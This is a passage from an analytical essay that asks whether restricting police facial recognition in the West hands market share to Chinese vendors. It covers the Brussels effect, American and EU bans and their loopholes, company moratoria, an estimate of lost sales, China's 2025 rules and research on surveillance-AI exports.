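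Xu's remarks also fit the race argument poorly, since he objected to a ban that should have helped his company. Perhaps he feared that other cities would copy it. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, saw regulation differently. In Paris at around the same time, he gave China's lack of internet regulation as a main reason for his company's growth and said of Europe's lawmaking, "I worry about the worries of Europe." Xu and Smith both hoped that rules would prevent something worse for sales. They argued that regulation is better for sales than a ban, which is not evidence that a ban helps sales.

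### The Brussels effect, and why a ban on use escapes it

*The European Union in a globalised world*, by the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2021), gives a reason to think that strict rules need not handicap the firms subject to them. The EU's market is so large that few global companies can afford to stay out, so most meet its standards there. Many then apply the same standards everywhere, because one way of working costs less than several. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. In the de jure version, foreign governments copy the EU's laws. Where the effect operates, competition between countries raises standards instead of lowering them.

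Bradford sets five conditions, and all of them have to hold.

| Condition | Why it matters | Does a ban on police use meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large market | Companies cannot afford to leave | The EU's does; San Francisco's does not |
| Capacity to regulate | Somebody has to write and enforce the rules | Yes, in the EU |
| Strict rules | A lax rule changes nothing elsewhere | Yes |
| Targets that cannot move away | Capital can leave, but consumers stay | Yes, since police forces stay too |
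| Products or conduct that are hard to divide by market | One version has to be cheaper than two | No |

The last condition comes down to a comparison of costs. A company will sell its strict version everywhere if

F + R > q × m

where F is the yearly cost of keeping a second, laxer version, R is the damage to its reputation from protecting foreigners less, q is the number of units it sells abroad, and m is the profit it gives up on each unit by selling the strict version. Say a second version of a camera costs $4 million a year to maintain, and the company sells 100,000 cameras abroad, on which the strict version earns $20 less. Selling one version saves $4 million and costs $2 million, so foreigners get the European camera even if reputation counts for nothing.

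A ban on use does not create a stricter version of the product that the vendor could sell elsewhere. The vendor already has the software, so F is close to zero, and following the ban abroad would mean giving up all the profit on every sale there. Only concern for its reputation could make the vendor do that. Peterson and Hoffman note, for example, that Valenciennes does not use all the features of its Huawei cameras because French law bans live facial recognition. The cameras still have those features, and Huawei could supply the same cameras to a country without such a law.

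Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion about the draft AI Act. They expected its bans to have mostly no de facto effect outside the EU, because companies would simply not offer the banned products there. But they allowed that a company might adjust a product to escape a ban and sell the adjusted version everywhere, or that a ban might make a product disreputable abroad. On reputation, they pointed to the American companies that stopped selling facial recognition to US police in 2020. Those companies acted before the European Commission proposed the Act, so the EU's ban cannot explain their decision.

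The parts of the AI Act that could change products are its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as testing, record-keeping and cybersecurity. These cover many biometric systems, and Siegmann and Anderljung thought some of the requirements were likely to spread beyond the EU, though less so for products that governments buy. The EU has since postponed them, and the postponement became law in July 2026, according to the dates in *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for biometrics and most other listed uses, and by 2 August 2030 for public authorities, according to EDRi. The EU's limits on live police use already apply, but they leave products as they are.

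In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) doubts that the Act will have much de facto effect, because vendors can easily tailor AI applications to each country and the main customers for many large systems are governments, which can set their own specifications. But he thinks other countries may copy the outright bans. Siegmann and Anderljung also considered copying more likely than voluntary compliance.

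Copying would matter commercially, because a country that adopts a ban also closes that part of its market to Chinese vendors. But Siegmann and Anderljung expected mainly liberal democracies to copy the bans, while Beraja and colleagues found that the governments that lean towards Chinese suppliers are autocracies and weak democracies. Siegmann and Anderljung also warned that two countries may pass similar laws because they face the same problem, not because one copied the other. Where the EU did influence another country's laws, critics see coercion. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from ITIF, the think tank that Castro spoke for, objects that the EU imposes its rules through conditions on market access, without regard for local needs.

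Influence over technical standards for facial recognition has mostly come from China. Greitens cites a 2019 Financial Times report that only Chinese companies had submitted surveillance standards to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, since 2016, and that the agency had approved half of them. Peterson and Hoffman add that many countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East adopt these standards, some of which recommend where to use the technology, such as in public places for the police. Taking part costs about $300,000 a year for each engineer, and a country with good laws at home still has to pay that to influence the standards.

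### Whether buyers pay for trust

Peterson and Hoffman argue for a different kind of product. They want the United States and its allies to prove at home that they can use facial recognition responsibly, and so offer the world a "viable alternative model." Under their proposal, Congress would require a warrant for police face searches and forbid searches of peaceful protesters. They also want public money for software that hides every face in a crowd except those an investigation needs. *Designing Alternatives to China's Surveillance State*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends similar research. This is an argument for regulation plus investment, because a city that only forbids its police to search faces does nothing to create such a product.

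Crum quotes a suggestion by Bradford that the EU could gain a commercial advantage if consumers prefer AI that meets high standards. That is conjecture, and it fits phones better than policing. Somebody who distrusts a phone's face unlock can buy another phone, but the people whose faces a city scans do not choose the vendor. In a Brookings survey of 2,000 American internet users in September 2018, 50% viewed facial recognition unfavourably and 27% favourably, but the public can influence police purchases only through politics, as San Franciscans did. Public trust is therefore probably worth most to vendors in democracies, where losing it can bring a ban.

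Officials abroad have tended to address concerns about trust by negotiating with the vendor they already have. Malta did so with Huawei after public objections. When Philippine legislators raised similar worries, Greitens reports, the interior secretary said that Filipinos would handle all the data and manage the project. Neither response involved replacing Huawei. These cases are a weak test because neither government appears to have been offered a privacy-protecting system with a loan as generous as China's.

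### When the cost is beside the point

Many people support limits on surveillance for reasons unrelated to trade. If it is wrong for the police to search the faces of everyone who passes a camera, a government should not allow it even if vendors lose revenue, just as the case against child labour does not depend on factory profits.

The standard defense of the race argument, that a rival will sell the technology anyway and restraint changes only who makes the money, has some force for exports but very little for use at home. If San Francisco's police stop running face searches, no Chinese company will run them instead. Residents get whatever protection the ban gives them, regardless of which company sells the technology in Nairobi.

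The same principle makes it hard to justify letting vendors keep exporting. In December 2023 Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International objected that EU lawmakers were debating bans on technologies with unacceptable risks while seeming ready to let companies sell them abroad (Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*). Meeting that objection would require export controls as well as domestic restraint. The satellite and drone cases suggest that some buyers would then go elsewhere, so a consistent moral position may cede more ground to rivals than the one the EU has taken.

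Whether a refusal to sell still matters when another seller steps in depends on what one thinks sellers are responsible for. Peterson and Hoffman recount 2010 reports that Libyan security agents had spied on journalists with technology from the French company Amesys. Had Amesys refused, Libya might have found another supplier. Someone who cares only about outcomes could conclude that the refusal would have achieved nothing, but someone who thinks companies should not take part in repression would still want it.

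Trade data cannot settle that disagreement, because two people could agree on every contract lost to a limit and still differ over whether freedom from face searches is worth the loss. Evidence does bear on some of the premises, such as whether a ban stops the searches and whether people abroad are worse off under Chinese systems than they would be under Western ones. On the second question, almost all the reports Hicks reviewed named the quality of a country's governance as the most important factor in whether it uses surveillance technology for repression.

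## What the restrictions stopped, in the West and in China

A limit at home can weaken a vendor only if it prevents purchases, and many of the best-known limits on facial recognition prevented few. Some applied to police forces that were not using the technology, others lasted a year or two, and the broadest American proposals never became law.

### American bans and their repeals

San Francisco's Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance of May 2019 changed little for the city's police, who had tested face recognition on booking photographs between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it when the Board of Supervisors voted. The law also created oversight of the city's other surveillance technology, according to *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, a statement by the ACLU of Northern California, which had campaigned for the law. The ordinance exempted the parts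 of the airport and port that federal agencies control. That December the supervisors had to amend it because its wording covered phones that city employees unlocked with their faces.

Officers could still ask a neighbouring force to run a search. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco's police had requested at least five searches from other agencies since the ban, without getting a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which passed its own ban in 2020, had received results from at least 13 such searches. These numbers are small for cities of that size, so the two bans probably kept searches rare.

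About twenty other cities and counties passed similar laws, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis. Portland, Oregon, also barred shops, hotels and restaurants from scanning the public. Vermont banned police use across the state in 2020. California stopped police from adding face recognition to body cameras for three years from January 2020, then let the ban lapse.

Some governments quickly lifted their bans. Virginia ended its ban on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the wider retreat from bans to a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) welcomed the trend, noting that Virginia's legislators had replaced the ban with rules.

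New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and partly reversed the ban in July 2022. According to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022), police needed a judge's approval and could use the software only to investigate 39 types of violent crime. But from 2022 officers also received live alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former policeman, when one of its cameras recognized someone on its watch list. Its network has about 5,000 private cameras, and the newer ones can recognize faces. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that the police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, after a Washington Post investigation, and then asked the city council to loosen the rules.

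The council declined to do so, but the searches seem to have continued. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes emails from November 2025 in which officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA to find suspects. A researcher who obtained the emails filed a complaint, which the police dismissed because, they said, sending a photograph was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley presumes that the practice goes on, though the records stop in November. The camera suppliers lost no sales because of the city's law, since private businesses and donors had bought the cameras.

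Stanley's history of live scanning matters more for the race argument than the New Orleans scandal does. Tampa's police tried it in 2001, and their logs showed that it had not identified anyone in the police database. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar technology but never turned it on, because they realized how much opposition it would meet. Apart from three small jurisdictions, two of which soon backed off, he knows of no other American city that tried it before Project NOLA. So even where no ban applied, American police had hardly any demand for live face recognition, which is central to China's safe city exports. Public opinion was the main restraint, and repealing the bans would not remove it.

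### Illinois, Congress and Homeland Security

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the best-known American law on biometric privacy, is older than any of the bans. It requires a private company to inform people in writing and get their written consent before it scans their faces. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Facebook's chief executive told senators in 2018 that special consent for face recognition was reasonable, and the company later settled an Illinois lawsuit for $650 million. In 2024 the state legislature reduced companies' liability by counting repeated scans of one person as a single violation.

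The law does not apply to government agencies, or to contractors while they work for state or local ones, so Illinois police could keep buying facial recognition. Clearview was an exception because its database contained the faces of people who had never consented. To settle a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed in May 2022 to stop selling access to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to anyone in Illinois, including the police. This is one of the few clear cases of a privacy law stopping an American vendor from selling to police.

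A national moratorium would have been a far more serious limit. In June 2020 Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, with Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley, introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology until Congress authorized it, and withheld some grants from state and local police who kept using it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but neither chamber ever voted on it. The limits that industry groups said in 2020 would lead to lost leadership therefore never took effect.

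Federal agencies adopted limits of their own. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Directive 026-11 in September 2023. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*, the directive said that the department did not use face recognition for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring." Officers could not use a match as the sole basis for a civil enforcement action such as an immigration arrest. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Homeland Security released update report on use of face recognition*, the department's report of 16 January 2025 described testing for bias and a right for citizens to opt out of uses unrelated to law enforcement.

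About four weeks later the directive disappeared from the department's website. The removal did not in itself repeal the directive, but it made the rules harder for travellers or their lawyers to invoke. The directive governed what officers did with a match and did not limit how much the department could spend on facial recognition, so vendors had little reason to object to it.

### Europe's ban on live search

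The EU's ban is stricter and covers about 450 million people, but it applies to one kind of use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the AI Act, sets out the current wording. Police may not use "real-time" remote biometric identification, meaning live one-to-many search, in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

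- finding missing people, or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use beforehand. In an emergency police can start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. They also have to assess the effects on people's rights and register the system in an EU database. A member state must pass a national law before its police can use the exceptions. Under the European Commission's guidelines, police may not scan a crowd for a shoplifter but may seek permission in cases such as terrorism, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned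 AI uses*.

The limits of the ban matter as much for vendors. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act classes as high-risk, and the Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security. The ban on live search also covers only its use by police, not the sale of the systems. For most other prohibited practices, such as building a face database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, the Act forbids selling the system too. A company can therefore legally sell a live search system to a European police force, which may use it only with permission.

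The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change this ban on live search by police. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the previous section described, and added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

National governments have done more to change what European police may do. Italy's attempt was the most contested. Its police already used the SARI system to search recorded images, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Italy* (2026). At Rome's Olimpico stadium, the authorities had a system that could compare a suspect's face with every spectator's. According to IrpiMedia (2026), the interior minister told the Senate in March 2025 that the system complied with privacy rules, but the data protection authority challenged it about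 two months later and the ministry suspended it.

A government decree in 2026 offered the missing legal basis. The draft let the police collect biometric data from everyone passing through sensitive places, such as squares and stadiums, and store it for seven days in case a crime occurred. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reported that the Commission responded by reminding Italy of the ban, while the data protection authority called the definition of sensitive places too broad. On 4 August the government approved the decree with changes, chiefly to the collection of biometric data in public, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). Live searches need a public prosecutor's approval, which lasts up to fifteen days and can be renewed (noze, *Italian AI Act decrees*). The decree took effect on 30 September,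 according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026).

Police in southern Sweden planned to start live facial recognition searches in Malmö in autumn 2026, and hoped to catch more contract killers. Gräsberg's *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2026) reports that the Swedish Bar Association had objected to parts of the proposal, including the rules under which prosecutors approve searches. Hungary's 2025 law went beyond the AI Act's exceptions by allowing real-time searches for minor infractions, and ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* argues that this breaks EU law. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that the European Commission began examining Hungary's plan to identify people at Budapest Pride.

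For vendors, the ban acts partly as a licensing system. Few European police forces were using live facial recognition when it took effect in February 2025, so it stopped little existing business. It may have prevented much more new business, because a police chief who can use a system only in serious cases, for fifteen days at a time, has less reason to buy one. But the ban also gave governments that wanted the technology a legal route to it, which Italy and Sweden have now taken. That route matters because data protection law alone had already shut down Italy's stadium system.

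European firms can still export systems they cannot sell at home because of how the Act defines its terms. "Placing on the market" means making a system available on the EU's own market, and "putting into service" means supplying it for use in the EU. A company in Paris that sold a scraped face database to a ministry in Africa would normally do neither. The EU's 2021 export regulation on dual-use goods can sometimes apply to such a sale. It requires a licence for surveillance tools that are not on the usual control lists if the authorities tell the exporter that the buyer may use them for repression. An exporter whose own checks suggest this must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

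### What the companies gave up

The company moratoria sounded broader than the laws, but the companies that announced them had few police customers to lose.

IBM told Congress on 8 June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. CNBC reported at the time that the business had brought IBM no significant revenue. Three years later IBM won a £54.7 million contract from the British Home Office for a biometric matching platform that would start with fingerprints and add faces later. IBM defended the contract by saying its pledge had covered general-purpose products and mass surveillance.

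Amazon's best-known police customer was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the office paid about $700 to load its booking photographs into Rekognition and about $7 a month for all its searches. Orlando's police ended their trial of Rekognition in July 2019, eleven months before the moratorium.

Microsoft said it had no existing sales of facial recognition to American police to give up. On 11 June 2020 its president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until Congress passed a national law grounded in human rights, which Congress has not done. In 2024 Microsoft extended the ban to facial recognition built on its Azure OpenAI service. The pledge did not cover foreign police, though Smith had earlier described turning down some sales on human rights grounds.

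In a decision unrelated to policing, Facebook, by then renamed Meta, announced in November 2021 that it would shut down the system that recognized users in photographs and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It kept DeepFace, the software behind the system. If any company's restraint deprived Western developers of data, it was probably Facebook's, but Facebook was not selling face recognition to anybody. In October 2024 Meta began using the technology again, to detect scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts, and in 2025 it extended this to Britain and the EU.

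### An upper bound on lost sales

Nobody publishes total police spending on facial recognition, but a deliberately generous estimate can show how much the restrictions could have cost vendors. Michigan is a good benchmark because both its state police and its largest city buy the technology. The state police contract with Idemia is worth almost $15 million, and Michigan has about 10 million people. Such contracts usually run for several years, but counting the full amount in a single year gives $1.50 per resident. Detroit signed a three-year contract with DataWorks Plus in 2017 for about $1 million, or about 50 cents per resident per year. Together, the two police forces therefore spend at most about $2 a year on facial recognition for each Detroit resident.

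The cities and counties that passed bans, together with Vermont, have at most about 10 million people, or 3% of the US population. That figure includes New Orleans, which repealed its ban, and all of Seattle, where the ban binds only the surrounding county's government and not the city's police. If each of these places would otherwise have spent as much as Michigan, vendors lost at most $20 million a year.

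The most generous assumption for the companies is that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft would have held every state and local police contract in the United States. Another approach is to assume that each of the country's roughly 700,000 police officers ran one search every day of the year at Amazon's 2020 list price of a tenth of a cent per image.

| Restraint | Calculation | Most that vendors could have lost in a year |
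| --- | --- | --- |
| Local bans and Vermont's | 10 million people × $2 | $20 million |
| Virginia's one-year ban | 8.6 million people × $2 | $17 million |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, if they had held every police contract | 331 million people × $2 | $660 million |
| Amazon, if every officer had searched daily at list price | 700,000 × 365 × $0.001 | $256,000 |
| Facebook | No police customers | $0 |

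The $660 million figure is far more than the three companies could have expected, yet it is only about 0.1% of their combined 2020 revenue of roughly $600 billion. It is also not a loss to the American industry as a whole, since a police force that could no longer buy from Amazon could buy from another vendor.

Local bans removed demand from every vendor at once. But the estimated $20 million is about 3% of what the same method gives for the whole country, so the bans can have removed only a small part of police demand. The early steps of the race argument depend on a large loss of home sales, and this loss looks too small to change what the industry could spend on research. A small vendor that had counted on Boston or San Francisco as a first customer might still have suffered, as the research on Chinese firms suggests.

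The estimate assumes that police would have gone on spending roughly as they did, so it could be too low if the bans also discouraged spending elsewhere. A police chief in a city without a ban may have decided not to buy facial recognition after watching Boston, and such decisions leave no record. If the true loss was five times as high, it would be $100 million a year, or about 15% of the national figure, and much harder to dismiss. The best check is what happened to use of the technology in places without a ban.

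### Use went on growing

Use of facial recognition grew, mostly because of national governments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 18 of the 24 agencies it surveyed had used the technology in the 2020 fiscal year. Ten planned to expand their use by 2023. Most of the 18 used it for digital access, such as unlocking phones, and only six reported using it for domestic law enforcement, so the figure of 18 overstates how widely federal officers were using it to search for suspects.

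Use has grown most visibly in immigration enforcement. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Clearview a new contract with $3.75 million up front and a reported total value of $9.2 million, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. The total is almost half of the $20 million that all the local bans could have cost vendors in a year, so one agency's spending can offset the sales lost to many city bans. The other federal purchases that the article lists are much smaller, including an $18,000 licence for the FBI and a $75,000 order from the Army.

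In June 2025 the technology news site 404 Media revealed that ICE agents were also using a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by pointing a phone camera at them. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 that the app had been used more than 100,000 times. Illinois has the country's strictest biometric privacy law, but that law cannot bind federal agents. The next month the Immigration Policy Tracking Project noted reports that DHS planned to combine its agencies' face recognition and other biometric platforms. At the border, American citizens may still opt out of being photographed for face matching, but other travellers may not, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP proposes expanding biometrics collection*.

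Police use of face recognition has grown quickly in Britain, which has neither banned it nor passed a dedicated law. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its policy left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and resumed. Police scanned about 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, the Guardian and Liberty Investigates found. They sent out camera vans 256 times, up from 63. Searches of the national police database rose 82%, to 252,798.

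London's Metropolitan Police credited live cameras with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. In January 2026 the government announced it would increase the number of vans from 10 to 50. Vendors gain from such growth, but 50 vans for all of England and Wales is a small order compared with the 12,000 cameras in a single Philippine project. If Britain is a fair guide to what American cities would have bought without their bans, the lost market for live systems was modest. It may not be, because the United States has far more police forces, many with more money to spend on equipment.

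The EU has moved in the same direction since its ban took effect. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes Italy's launch as part of a flurry of activity around live face recognition in Europe.

### China's own limits

China restricts facial recognition too. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) jointly with the police ministry, and they took effect on 1 June 2025. They are stricter for shops, landlords and app makers than anything in American federal law.

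An organization that relies on people's consent must obtain it separately from other permissions, and people can withdraw it. For children under 14, a parent or guardian must agree. A business may not make a face scan the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose, and it must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses. Face data must normally stay on the device that collected it. An organization that stores the faces of 100,000 people must file its purposes, security measures and impact assessment with the provincial regulator within 30 working days. Nobody may install facial recognition equipment in hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms or toilets.

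Some of these rules came from court cases. Baker McKenzie's *China* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that Chinese judges had generally ruled against property managers who made a face scan the only way for residents to enter their housing compounds. The measures extended that principle to almost every use of facial recognition.

The regulator also loosened its proposals. Its 2023 draft would have required filing at 10,000 people rather than 100,000, and would have made organizations prefer other methods wherever those worked equally well. The final text dropped the draft's high minimum security standard for systems that serve the public. Baker McKenzie reports that the regulator wanted to avoid excessive restraint and to balance protection with innovation. So Beijing worried that regulation would hurt Chinese industry, much as American trade bodies worried about theirs, but it still adopted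 the rules.

The measures barely affect the parts of the Chinese market that matter most for exports. They do not apply to research and development or to training algorithms, an exemption that CSET's translators call a loophole. Baker McKenzie believes the general data protection law probably still applies to such work, but considers the point unclear. Either way, the exemption makes the measures less likely to cut off Chinese vendors' training data.

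China's measures do not formally exempt the police. They bind any organization that decides why and how to process face data, which would include a police force. Baker McKenzie gives the standard police use, comparing people on camera with a database of fugitives, as an example of a search that the measures cover. But the measures allow cameras in public places if they are necessary for public security and there are clear signs, and China's data protection law does not require consent to collect faces solely for that purpose. No judge has to approve a search, and the police are among the authorities that enforce the rules.

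| Question | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May police search faces live in public places? | No, with exceptions for victims, imminent threats and serious crimes | Yes, where necessary for public security and with signs |
| Who approves each police search? | A judicial or independent authority, beforehand except in emergencies | Nobody outside the police |
| May a company build a database from faces scraped off the internet? | No, if the scraping is untargeted | The measures contain no specific ban |
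| What must private users do? | Have a legal ground under data protection law, usually explicit consent | Obtain separate consent if they rely on it, and offer an alternative to face checks |
| Who must register? | Police, for each live system | Any organization storing 100,000 faces |
| Are research and training covered? | Not by the AI Act before a system is on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions; data protection law still applies | Not by the measures; general data protection law probably still applies |

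Chinese and Western rules are most alike in what they require of private companies and differ most on live search by police. Beraja and colleagues traced much of Chinese vendors' new software to police contracts, and China's rules let the police keep buying. Defenders of the race argument can therefore fairly say that Chinese regulation does not restrict the demand that helps vendors most. Western limits on police use do restrict that kind of demand, but the American limits cover at most a few percent of it, and the EU's limit applies to a use that European police had barely begun.

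## Who exports facial recognition, and since when

If the race argument is right, Chinese vendors should also have won foreign customers after the restrictions of 2019 and 2020 who would otherwise have gone to American vendors. Testing this requires a record of who sold surveillance AI to whom, and in which year. Customs statistics don't provide one because the international product codes have no entry for AI, so researchers have had to assemble their own, mostly from press releases and news stories.

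### How researchers counted the deals

Much of this work starts from *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), a survey of public sources on 176 countries for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. It found 75 countries whose governments used AI for surveillance, 64 of them with facial recognition. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32, so at least 20 countries bought from both. Huawei alone had customers in 50 countries. The largest suppliers from outside China were NEC of Japan, with customers in 14 countries, and IBM, with customers in 11.

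In *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, the video surveillance trade publication IPVM reported many mistakes in Feldstein's sources. It found that some of the sources described ordinary cameras with no AI, including two case studies from 2009. Feldstein's index named SenseTime as a key company only in Mongolia and left out the Chinese face-recognition developer Megvii. It named AnyVision, which IPVM considered the largest facial recognition company outside China, only in its home country of Israel. IPVM concluded that Huawei and IBM ranked high largely because they had documented their projects well. Feldstein removed some of the mistaken sources and explained that he was looking for large-scale government use, so a police department with a few smart cameras was of little interest to him.

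Beraja and colleagues began their 2025 study of trade with Feldstein's bibliography of 1,300 items. They wrote a program to download each source and used language software to pick out the exporting country, importing country, company and year. Research assistants then checked whether each source described a real deal, and found that only 313 of the 1,300 did.

Next the researchers searched the website of every company in Feldstein's report, and news about each one, and processed the 15,351 additional sources in the same way. To see how many deals the software missed, they read all 206 sources about Google it had rejected and found two real deals. By then they had 1,377 deals. Finally, in case Carnegie's set of companies was unrepresentative, they took 2,878 surveillance AI firms from Capital IQ, a financial database, and repeated the search for those they had not already covered.

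The researchers counted 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Most of their analysis covers only the 100 largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals, 238 of them Chinese and 211 American. China's deals reached 83 of these countries and America's reached 57. In smart city deals alone, China had 158 and Germany was second with 124.

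### How large China's lead is

China leads the United States in the number of deals by 13% to 57%, depending on the count. The December 2022 draft of the same study gives 201 Chinese deals and 128 American ones in its introduction, but 238 and 211 further on. A summary table in the 2025 version shows an average of 1.9 deals from China and 1.6 from the United States for each of the 100 economies, which implies totals of about 190 and 160. China's lead in the number of client countries is larger and harder to dismiss.

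Neither China, with 15% of all deals, nor the United States, with 13%, dominates the trade. The other 34 exporting countries made more than 70% of the deals. This matters for the fourth link of the race argument, that the rival country's vendors pick up whatever home vendors lose. If an American vendor dropped out of a deal, and other countries' vendors replaced it in proportion to the deals each country already has, a Chinese firm would get the deal about 18% of the time. By the averages in the summary table, the chance would be about 10% in a mature democracy and 29% in an autocracy or weak democracy. The true chance is probably higher for cheap systems, where Chinese firms compete hardest, but a German, Japanese or Israeli firm would often win instead.

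Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, observes that most governments, especially rich ones, avoid depending on suppliers from a single country. Saudi Arabia hired Huawei to build safe cities, bought facial recognition cameras from NEC and mass surveillance systems from the British arms maker BAE, and used cloud servers run by Google and Microsoft. European and American vendors have also sold AI surveillance tools to China. A sale by one country's vendor therefore often leaves room for vendors from other countries.

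The number of deals is a poor measure of their value. A simple count gives the Philippine camera project, worth close to $400 million, the same weight as Huawei's gift of 240 cameras to Valenciennes. Beraja and colleagues found a price for only about 5% of the deals, or roughly 80 contracts. Among these, the median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million and the median contract from elsewhere $21.5 million. The similar medians are somewhat reassuring for comparisons based on the number of deals, but governments and firms may publish prices mainly for their biggest projects.

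### What the comparative advantage measures

The headline finding of the study is that China has a comparative advantage in surveillance AI. To measure it, the researchers compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment. They took each combination of a selling country, a buying country and a product, about 402,000 in all, and estimated the chance that any trade had taken place:

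trade = β₀ + β₁(China) + β₂(AI) + β₃(China × AI) + controls + error

"China" is 1 when China is the seller, and "AI" is 1 when the product is surveillance AI; both are otherwise 0. The controls allow for the size of the two economies and the distance between them, since large economies that are close together trade more. β₂ measures how much more or less often other countries sell surveillance AI than other advanced products, and β₃ measures how much China differs from them in this.

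The estimates were −0.026 for β₁, −0.356 for β₂ and 0.474 for β₃. They are easier to follow with a made-up starting point. Suppose an ordinary exporter has a 40% chance of selling a given advanced product to a given country. The estimates then imply these chances:

| Seller | Other advanced products | Surveillance AI | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other exporters | 40.0% | 4.4% | −35.6 points |
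| China | 37.4% | 49.2% | +11.8 points |
| China minus the others | −2.6 points | +44.8 points | +47.4 points |

China is 11.8 percentage points more likely to have sold a country surveillance AI than another advanced product, while other exporters are 35.6 points less likely. The 47.4 points are the difference between those two gaps. One sentence in the paper describes them as the gap between China's AI exports and its exports of other advanced products, which is only 11.8 points. For smart city deals alone, China's gap shrinks to 2.6 points, so China is about as likely to have sold a country a smart city system as a typical advanced product.

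Three-quarters of the 47.4 points come from the rarity of surveillance AI among other countries' exports. Only 33 of the 100 largest economies exported any, which is part of the reason China's advantage over the average country is so large. Comparing China with the United States is more useful for a debate about American restraint. The direct estimate of China's extra advantage over the United States is 17.2 points, rising to as much as 24.1 with further controls. The standard error is about 4 points, so the difference is real, but 17.2 points is well under half of 47.4.

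The researchers also relied on announcements for AI exports but used customs records for the other advanced products. Customs records pick up even small shipments, and their categories are broad enough to include steam turbines and radioactive materials. Some of the 35.6-point gap may therefore reflect how each kind of trade is recorded. The comparison between China and the other countries should still be roughly right if announcements miss the same share of every country's AI sales, but it exaggerates China's advantage if Chinese firms announce their deals more readily. The researchers limited the problem by measuring only whether two countries traded at all, and they got a similar result when they used the number of deals.

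They also tested the popular explanation that Chinese loans and aid secure these contracts, as the Philippine and African cases suggest. Countries that received more Chinese aid were hardly more likely to import China's surveillance AI, relative to its other advanced exports. One standard deviation more aid went with a 0.4-point higher chance, but the standard error was 4.9 points, so the true effect could be as large as ten points in either direction. When they counted only direct financing, the estimate rose to 3.6 points and was close to statistically significant. These results are weak evidence against the importance of loans, and they do not outweigh the cases in which a Chinese bank paid for nearly the whole project.

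### Firms that keep quiet, and products that aren't facial recognition

Counting exports from announcements favours firms that like publicity, and American vendors may prefer not to advertise sales to unpopular governments. Beraja and colleagues point out that firms do announce such sales, and reproduce an American company's press release about Kuwait. When they dropped the United States from the data as a further check, China's advantage over the remaining exporters rose slightly, to 49.4 points.

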